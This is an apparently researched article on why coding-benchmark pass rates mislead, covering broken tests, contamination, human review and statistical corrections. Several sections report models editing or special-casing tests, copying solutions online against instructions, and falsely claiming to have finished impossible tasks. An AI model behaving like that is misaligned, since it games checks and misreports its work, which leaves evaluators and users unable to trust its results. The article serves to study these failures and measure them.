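Aggarwal and Hu's estimate is higher still. They used two language models from different companies to check every task and its tests, and flagged a task only if both models classified its tests as too strict. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

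### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Five months later, it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for deeper review.

OpenAI reviewed the 286 tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents explored each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher then made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them.

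OpenAI sorted the problems into four kinds, which bias the pass rate in different directions. The first two examples below come from its February audit, and the other two come from Dan and colleagues.

| Flaw | Usual error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | False fails | The tests need a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions |
| Underspecified prompt | False fails | The issue describes one bug, but the tests check the repair of three |
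| Low-coverage tests | False passes | A cache that stores nothing passes |
| Misleading prompt | False fails | The description specifies one type of input, but the test supplies another |

A misleading prompt can also produce a false pass if a model's solution doesn't follow the prompt but happens to pass the tests.

Low-coverage tests were the main point of disagreement. The engineers named them as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because an audit that relies partly on models' failures is better at finding unfair tests than lenient ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026) began by examining 100 random tasks with Claude's help and found lenient tests to be one of the most common problems. It also found a task whose tests require a bug, so an agent that follows the requirements fails. The project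 had mistakenly made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before the project corrected this.

### How a system can pass a broken task

Systems can pass broken tasks, so a score above 70% is possible even if 30% of the tasks are broken. The highest score that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, which is about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review judged broken, the system must have passed the other 56. On the engineers' count of 249 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105.

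A broken task can still be possible to pass. Low-coverage tests make a task easier, but they can't explain all of these passes. They were the main flaw in about 30 tasks by the agent-assisted count and 69 by the engineers' count, so at least 26 passes by the first count and 36 by the second were on tasks with a different main flaw.

Overly strict tests reject some correct solutions but not all. A model may choose the name the tests expect because it follows the project's conventions, or by luck. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the tasks with overly strict tests, compared with 88% of the other tasks.

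The audit therefore leaves the system's score on sound tasks very uncertain. The system solved 387 of the 531 sound tasks (73%) if it passed all 200 broken ones, and all 531 if it passed only 56 of the broken ones. Anyone with the results for each task could calculate the actual figure, so developers should publish those results along with the total.

### Answers that models remember or look up

A model may also pass an unfair test because its training data contained the benchmark's tasks or solutions, a problem called contamination. OpenAI began to suspect contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's audit had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

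OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in 15-turn conversations. GPT-5 had the solutions, so a judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. For one task, Gemini did so from the identification number alone. This is convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

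Agents with internet access can look up a solution. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are equivalent to 15.6 percentage points on the benchmark. The model could evidently solve most of the 351 tasks without copying, but nobody could have learned that from the original pass rate.

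Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying solutions from projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Forbidding such copying isn't enough to prevent it. In one experiment, *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, gave models open internet access but told them not to cheat. A panel of judge models flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the source code.

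Benchmark operators can prevent such lookups by deleting the project's later history and cutting off internet access. These steps don't help if the solution was in the model's training data, so new or private tasks are a better defence against that problem.

### What repairs did to the scores

Dan and colleagues, who include an original SWE-Bench Pro author, repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Their figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 247 of the 480 had faults in the grading software or its setup. For example, one program that read the test results sometimes assigned them to the wrong file.

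When a test required something that the description didn't state, they usually added the requirement to the description and left the test unchanged, reasoning that weakening the test would change what the benchmark measures. If a test depended on how the reference solution happened to be written, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have revealed the solution.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The researchers looked closely at 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Before the repairs, 18 of these tasks had not been solved by any system they tried. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15 of the 18. This is good evidence that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the last failures. The score doesn't show that Opus 5 can do 99.4% of similar work for an employer, because real requests are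 usually vaguer and the benchmark's solutions have been public for years.

Aggarwal and Hu instead had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified to accept other reasonable solutions, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% passed, which added 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions. Some of the new passes are probably false, because 29% of failed patches also passed when the researchers loosened the tests in the same way for tasks that neither language model had flagged.

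### Searching for wrong patches that pass

Other researchers have looked for the opposite error by adding tests. In an early example, Liu and colleagues published EvalPlus in 2023, which greatly expanded the tests for two popular sets of short programming exercises and showed that the original tests were inadequate. Adding tests to large software projects is harder, because whoever writes a test has to work out where it belongs and which other parts of the project it needs.

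*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write new tests for SWE-bench. The researchers ran these on the reference solution and on each patch that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. One task was to make seaborn, a library for drawing charts, ignore missing data when it fits a curve. The original test used data with gaps in both the x and y values. One AI-written patch passed that test but crashed when only the x values had gaps.

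They found 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes, 169 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Of those 169, 79 had passed because the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs misread the names of some tests, not because the tests were weak. After all the corrections, 11 of the 45 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed rank. The top two, previously at 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined the passing patches of three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed at least one.

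They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that one patch passes and another fails. On these tests, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference solution. A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of them by hand. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and four were correct, but couldn't classify the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behaviour in question. Counting only the certain mistakes, they estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that these patches had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

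*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more errors with a more aggressive method. A language model writes plausible but wrong patches, and whenever one passes the tests, the method adds a test to catch it. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

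Some of these rejections may be false fails. When the researchers inspected their new tests, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests tied to details of the reference solution, and they corrected those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this count concerns tests, so it doesn't give the share of good patches that the new tests reject. Estimating that share would require running the new tests on many solutions already known to be correct. Given how many patches Wang and colleagues could not classify, 19.8% is best read as the share that fails a stricter standard, and some of those patches may be reasonable answers to a vague request.

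Some tests in SWE-bench Verified are evidently too weak and others too strict, so fixing only one of these problems can make a score less accurate. *TestJack* (2026) offers a warning sign for anyone who adds a test. If the task description doesn't state a requirement and most models that pass the original tests don't meet it, the description may be ambiguous. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, are underspecified.

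### Tests that no honest solution can pass

A reviewer can't always tell a shortcut from an unusual but honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests so that they contradict the task. A correct solution then fails, so any solution that passes must have used a shortcut.

They alter the tests in two ways. In a "one-off" task, a language model changes one expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 when the correct result is 2. In a "conflicting" task, the model keeps the original check and adds a second one that contradicts it. The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. Agents can see and edit the tests, but are instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that contradicts the description.

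GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests anyway, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently.

These rates depend heavily on the conditions:

- **Instructions:** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 took shortcuts 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.
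- **A way out:** When GPT-5 could end a conflicting SWE-bench task by asking for human help, its rate fell from 54% to 9%. The same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
- **Access to the tests:** Hiding the tests cut the rate almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so the 76% figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary SWE-bench passes come from cheating. It is more relevant to a company that lets a coding agent see and edit the tests.

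Zhong and colleagues checked that ImpossibleBench's altered SWE-bench tests rejected both the original solution and an empty patch, but a broken test file also rejects both. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused these tasks, found that the alterations had broken the test files in 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones. Some of the files no longer compiled. A useful third check would have been to run a deliberately dishonest solution, written to satisfy the altered test, which should pass if the test file works.

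### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

ImpossibleBench tests what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes cheating in that situation from taking a shortcut when an honest solution is available, as it usually is on a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that agents could also do properly. Seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs, and instructions that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in 89 command-line tasks and automatically detects when an agent uses one.

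*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) divides the tests into those the agent can see, which check each feature separately, and hidden tests, which check the same features in combination. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of exploitation. Ordinary mistakes in combining features would also produce a gap, so it is safer to read it as the amount by which the visible pass rate overstates how well the program works.

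Results for newer models are mixed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined passes on selected SWE-Bench Pro tasks and counted those that broke the rules:

| Model | Passes examined | Passes that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

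Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were given different tasks, so the useful comparison is between versions from the same company. Both newer models did far better than their predecessors, although a result of 0 out of 96 is consistent with a true rate of almost 4%.

But progress hasn't been steady. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*.

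How evaluators count passes obtained by cheating can greatly change the result. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR said that none of these numbers was "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

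## Having qualified people judge a sample

An audit can find broken tasks, but it doesn't measure how often a passing output is good. Measuring that requires reference judgements on a sample of outputs, which are slow and expensive to collect. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI systems' work with human work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour, and each model needed nine comparisons per task, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

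### Who is qualified

A reviewer needs to know what the output is for and how such work usually goes wrong. For a patch to an open-source project, the best reviewers are the project's maintainers, who know its conventions and decide whether to accept the patch. GDPval required the professionals who wrote its tasks to have at least four years' experience in the occupation and to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Other experts in the same occupations then graded the work.

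Many studies are less strict about who reviews the AI's work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers in which people judged long AI-written texts. Of these papers, 29% gave no information about the reviewers' backgrounds. Among those that did, half used experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors, who have a stake in the result.

Some researchers now delegate part of this work to AI. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), AI agents applied written rules to label 90 patches, and each of the three authors checked 30. Elsewhere in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, settled disagreements about how to classify code reviews, and no person checked the results. Shen and colleagues disclose this, but labels that no person has checked can't serve as reference judgements, because the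 model that makes them may make the same mistakes as the models under test.

### Which outputs to review

The simplest choice is a random sample. If reviewers approve 60 of 100 randomly chosen outputs, the true share is probably within ten points of 60%. Mei and colleagues found that the median sample size in the papers they read was 170, and that none of the researchers had calculated beforehand how large a sample they needed.

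The sample must include outputs that the grader failed, because all the false fails are among them. If failures are rare, a random sample will contain too few, so it is better to sample passes and failures separately and then weight the results. Suppose the tests pass 900 of 1,000 patches, and reviewers read 50 passes and 50 failures. They approve 30 of the passes and five of the failures, so they consider 65 patches bad, of which the tests caught 45. Without weighting, the specificity would be 69%. But each pass they read represents 18 patches, and each failure only two. With those weights, there are about 450 bad patches, of which the tests caught about 90, so the specificity is about 20%.

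*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) uses a judge model to match AI predictions with later papers. Eight people labelled pairs of predictions and papers, including some from the groups without a match. About 46% of the automated matches were right, which people could have found by checking the matches alone. Because they also labelled pairs the judge had rejected, the study could estimate how many true matches it had missed. The weighted estimate was that the automated method had found only 4.3% of them.

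Reviewers can also save time by rechecking only the outputs on which the grader and an existing label disagree, but this can only raise the grader's measured accuracy. When a reviewer finds that the label was wrong, the grader's apparent mistake counts as correct. Nobody rechecks the outputs on which the two agree but are both wrong, so those still count as correct.

A sample of deliberately hard cases is useful for choosing between judge models, but it doesn't measure their usual accuracy. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), one judge model's judgments matched people's on 87% of a set of hard cases and 94% of a set with the natural mix of cases.

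### What reviewers should know

Reviewers should not know the grader's verdict, or they may defer to it. They also should not know whether a person or an AI system produced the output. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers closed pull requests for no stated reason except that they looked AI-generated. Others refused on principle to review AI-written code.

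Hiding which system produced a response is hard when systems have recognisable styles. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Blinding also removes information that maintainers legitimately use. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. AI authorship alone did not make them reject a change, but they wanted to see that a person understood it, would answer questions and would maintain the code after it was merged. A blind review can therefore estimate how good the code is, but not how often a project would accept the same code from a stranger who never replies.

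Written criteria help reviewers judge the same thing. Experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, compared with 71% in GDPval. MKA's criteria are factual checks, such as whether a calculated value is within a set tolerance. GDPval's experts had to decide which piece of work was better overall, and they often considered style and layout as well as accuracy. MKA's higher agreement rate therefore reflects an easier question, and designers could reach the same rate by leaving everything that requires judgement out of a benchmark.

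### Outputs with known answers

The sample should include some outputs whose quality is already known, mixed in without labels. The rate at which reviewers accept good human work, such as patches that a project has already merged, provides a human baseline. If they reject much of this work, a low acceptance rate for AI work may partly reflect harsh or inconsistent reviewing.

Including work known to be bad tests whether reviewers are paying attention. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), reviewers of research proposals recognised deliberately naive proposals 11 times out of 12, though with so few trials the true rate could be as low as about 62%. Work of intermediate quality is useful too. For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues required each task's author to write four solutions that should earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the criteria could separate them.

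### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

At least two people should independently review some of the same outputs. Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict, is easy to understand but includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose maintainers A and B review the same 100 patches:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 40 | 15 | 55 |
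| A rejects | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 patches, so their observed agreement is 0.75. If A accepted 55% at random and B accepted 50% at random, both would accept 27.5% of the patches and both would reject 22.5%, for an expected agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

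A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one common minimum for strong agreement and says many texts require 0.80.

A judge model's agreement with people is often more informative when compared with people's agreement with one another. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) used people and a judge model to decide whether one pull request had repaired an earlier one. The kappa was 0.78 between the judge and the people, and 0.77 between the people. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, although all of them could have made the same mistakes.

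Kappa can be misleading when nearly every output gets the same verdict. Two reviewers who each accept 95% of outputs at random will agree on 90.5% of them, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates AI summaries of court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality even though 78.6% of the ratings were identical. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for lopsided samples and reports raw agreement and two alternative statistics instead. Readers can judge agreement most easily from the full table of verdicts.

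*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing 50 outputs that the judge had passed and 50 that it had failed. Two authors labelled them without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which model had produced each output. Their labels overlapped on 22 outputs and agreed on 20 of them. With so few shared outputs, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 99%, which is too wide a range to tell good agreement from mediocre.

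### When experts disagree for good reasons

Mei and colleagues point out that low agreement can come from unclear instructions or from real differences of opinion. In the study of research forecasts, the reviewers' kappa was only about 0.14. The reviewers received brief instructions, while the judge model had detailed criteria with examples, so some of the reviewers' disagreement may have been about what counted as a match.

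To find out why reviewers disagree, researchers can have them give their verdicts independently and then explain the ones on which they differ. If the reviewers understood the task differently, the researchers should rewrite the criteria and collect new verdicts on fresh outputs. If they understood it the same way, the disagreement may be legitimate. For example, one maintainer may reject a patch because it changes behaviour that existing users rely on, while another accepts it because it makes the code much simpler.

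Mei and colleagues found that about 30% of the papers they read described how disagreements were resolved, most often by majority vote. A majority vote hides how divided the reviewers were. Keeping every verdict is better, because a report can then state, for example, that all three reviewers accepted 40% of the patches, at least two accepted 55%, and at least one accepted 70%. The 40% is the relevant figure for a company that lets any reviewer block a change.

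Researchers can also check whether their conclusion depends on any one judge. In *What Proves You Wrong*, reviewers agreed only modestly about which research proposal was best, but leaving out any one reviewer did not change the ranking of the four models. Their verdicts therefore supported a ranking of the models, even though they were unreliable on individual proposals.

In medicine, experts may disagree so much that no single diagnosis can serve as the reference. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) compares how well a model agrees with doctors to how well the doctors agree with each other. Measured by kappa, the model DeepSeek-V3 was indistinguishable from another expert. The paper treats this as a weakness of kappa, which counts two closely related diagnoses as a complete disagreement, and recommends other measures of relative agreement.

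### METR's review of SWE-bench Verified

METR (2026) used many of these methods to find out whether maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. It recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

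The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts imply that 265 of the patches had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

METR put each patch in a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state before the original repair. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They reviewed different models' patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient between rounds.

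METR also gave the maintainers 47 randomly chosen patches that their projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted 32 of them (68%), rejecting almost a third of the code that their own projects had once accepted. They still judged these patches to be about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, which suggests that many of the objections were about finishing touches.

Without this control, METR would have blamed the AI systems for all the rejections. But the baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

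### What the maintainers decided

Across the five models, about 56% of patches passed the tests. METR had the maintainers review the passing patches and counted the failing ones as rejections. The acceptance rate was about 21%, which is 34.9 percentage points below the pass rate. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance, was 2.2 points.

METR's main result expresses each rate as a percentage of the rate for human patches, which was 100% on the tests and 68% with the maintainers. This reduces the gap between the two rates to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

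They rejected patches for three main reasons:

- The patch did not fix the issue, or the fix had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue. Opus 4 improved on 3.7 Sonnet mainly by producing fewer patches that failed the tests and more that had only quality problems. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

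A patch that doesn't fix the issue is a false pass for any user, but one that only breaks the project's style rules is a false pass only if the target outcome includes maintainability. For somebody who just needs working code, the 24.2-point gap therefore overstates the tests' mistakes. Trivial complaints don't explain the whole gap. When METR counted every patch that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the adjusted scores were still about half of the test scores.

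METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time. For Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was determined by the tests and eight minutes when it was determined by the maintainers. These estimates are less reliable than the gap in acceptance because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length.

### The patches that had failed the tests

Counting every failing patch as a rejection assumes that no good patch fails the tests. METR checked this with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. Only one issue (3.7%) had a patch that failed the tests but that a maintainer would have merged.

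This is weak support for the assumption. The patches came from a trial run and a later check, so they were not a random sample. One issue in 27 is also consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. About 44% of all the patches failed the tests, so accepting 3.7% of those would raise the overall acceptance rate by less than two percentage points, while accepting 19% would raise it by about eight. METR expected few such errors because people had screened the benchmark, but OpenAI's audit, published a month earlier, had found overly strict tests in at least 49 of the 500 tasks.

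### Whether the gap is widening

The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 points a year after adjustment. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also changes greatly with the models and projects included:

| Data included | Gap in points (standard error) | Slower growth in acceptance, points a year (standard error) |
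|---|---|---|
| All, before adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| All, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The third row leaves out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out. The sign is reversed for scikit-learn, where acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. The gap appears in every row, so it is much better established than the trend.

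Even if the pass rate really did grow faster than the acceptance rate, that would not show that passing patches were getting worse. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30%. The gap between the two rates grows from 20 to 30 points, although a passing patch is as likely to be good as before.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the maintainers' acceptance rates: a steady rise, a single jump in late 2024, and no change. It fitted each description to the data with one point left out, then measured the error in predicting that point. No change had the smallest error (0.0100), followed by the jump (0.0117) and the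 steady rise (0.0129).

Five data points can't support that. With 95 issues per model, chance alone typically moves a model's acceptance rate by about four points before adjustment. With so few noisy points, a flat line can easily predict better than a sloped one even when models are improving, because fitting it requires estimating fewer parameters. The test also favours no change over the jump that the author thinks happened. Three of the five models are Sonnets, Anthropic's mid-sized models, so the series is a poor record of the best available systems. The data are compatible with slow improvement or none, and they end with a model from September 2025.

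### Which way the study's limits push

Some of the study's conditions probably made the gap larger than it would be in ordinary use. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. A request for a small correction therefore counted as a rejection. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review.

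The age of the models probably also limits what the results show about current systems. Newer models may write code that maintainers like better, but developers may also have improved test scores faster than quality. Patches from 2025 can't show whether either has happened.

The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had merged them. If that made them more willing to accept those patches, the human baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

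Other conditions favoured the AI systems. METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, though many projects would insist on having tests. It also told them the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less likely to suspect bugs.

The lack of automated checks could have raised or lowered acceptance rates. Projects normally run their tests and style checks on every proposed change, but METR could not do this with the old versions. A maintainer might reject a patch out of caution, or accept one with a fault that the checks would have caught. The human patches went through the same process, so the adjustment should remove some of this effect.

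The results may also not apply to other projects. The gap was more than twice as large for pytest as for scikit-learn, but pytest had only one reviewer, so the difference could reflect either the project's standards or that reviewer's own strictness.

### The smaller pilot in 2025

METR had tried a simpler version in August 2025 to find out why models that did well on benchmarks weren't more useful. An earlier METR experiment had found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they used AI tools. Such experiments have since become harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the data from a follow-up as unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

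For the pilot, METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. It passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's own staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Each had at least three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
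|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests | 4 | 10 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or similar errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other quality problems | 2 | 7 |

Passing the tests was a good sign that the main function worked, but apparently not that the rest was in order.

The pilot's result of "none of 15" is compatible with the later study's much better result. Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. If maintainers accepted 38% of passing patches, roughly the unadjusted share in the 2026 study, there would be a 15% chance of them rejecting all four. The pilot's tasks were also much larger, with human solutions changing over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Its reviewers also penalised missing tests, which the 2026 maintainers ignored.

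The pilot was weaker in other respects. Its reviewers didn't maintain the projects and knew that an AI system had written the patches, and METR didn't have them review human patches as a baseline. But METR also estimated how long each patch would take to fix. Its rough estimate for the four passing patches averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task. An acceptance rate counts all four as failures, although a developer might have saved time by starting from any of them.

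## Correcting a pass rate and comparing systems

Reference judgements on a sample of outputs provide estimates of a grader's sensitivity and specificity, which make it possible to correct its pass rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the observed rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

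Suppose a system passes 60% of 500 tasks, and the tests have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. The true rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or 46%. About 44 of the 60 percentage points came from good outputs and 16 from bad ones.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator.

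The formula can also give impossible answers. With the same tests, it would give a system that passed 25% of the tasks a true rate of −8%. Chance can produce a slightly negative result, but a clearly negative one suggests that the specificity was measured on outputs unlike this system's.

### What the correction does to the margin of error

With 500 tasks, the raw rate of 60% has a standard error of 2.2 points. The corrected rate is less certain, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its variance as the sum of three terms, divided by J squared. If each error rate comes from 100 human-labelled outputs, the terms are:

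| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 500 tasks | 0.60 × 0.40 / 500 | 0.00048 |
| Specificity, from 100 bad outputs | (1 − 0.46)² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 | 0.00061 |
| Sensitivity, from 100 good outputs | 0.46² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 | 0.00010 |
| Sum | | 0.00119 |

The square root of the sum is 0.0345, and dividing by J (0.65) gives a standard error of 5.3 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 36% and 57%. The raw rate's margin of error runs from 56% to 64%, which looks more precise, but even the lower end of that range is ten points above the best estimate.

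Running 5,000 tasks instead of 500 would lower the standard error only to 4.2 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. The specificity contributes six times as much uncertainty as the sensitivity, so labelling bad outputs is more useful here. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad outputs first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In this example, the best division of the 200 labels would be about 142 bad outputs and 58 good ones, but this would reduce the standard error only from 5.3 to 5.1 points.

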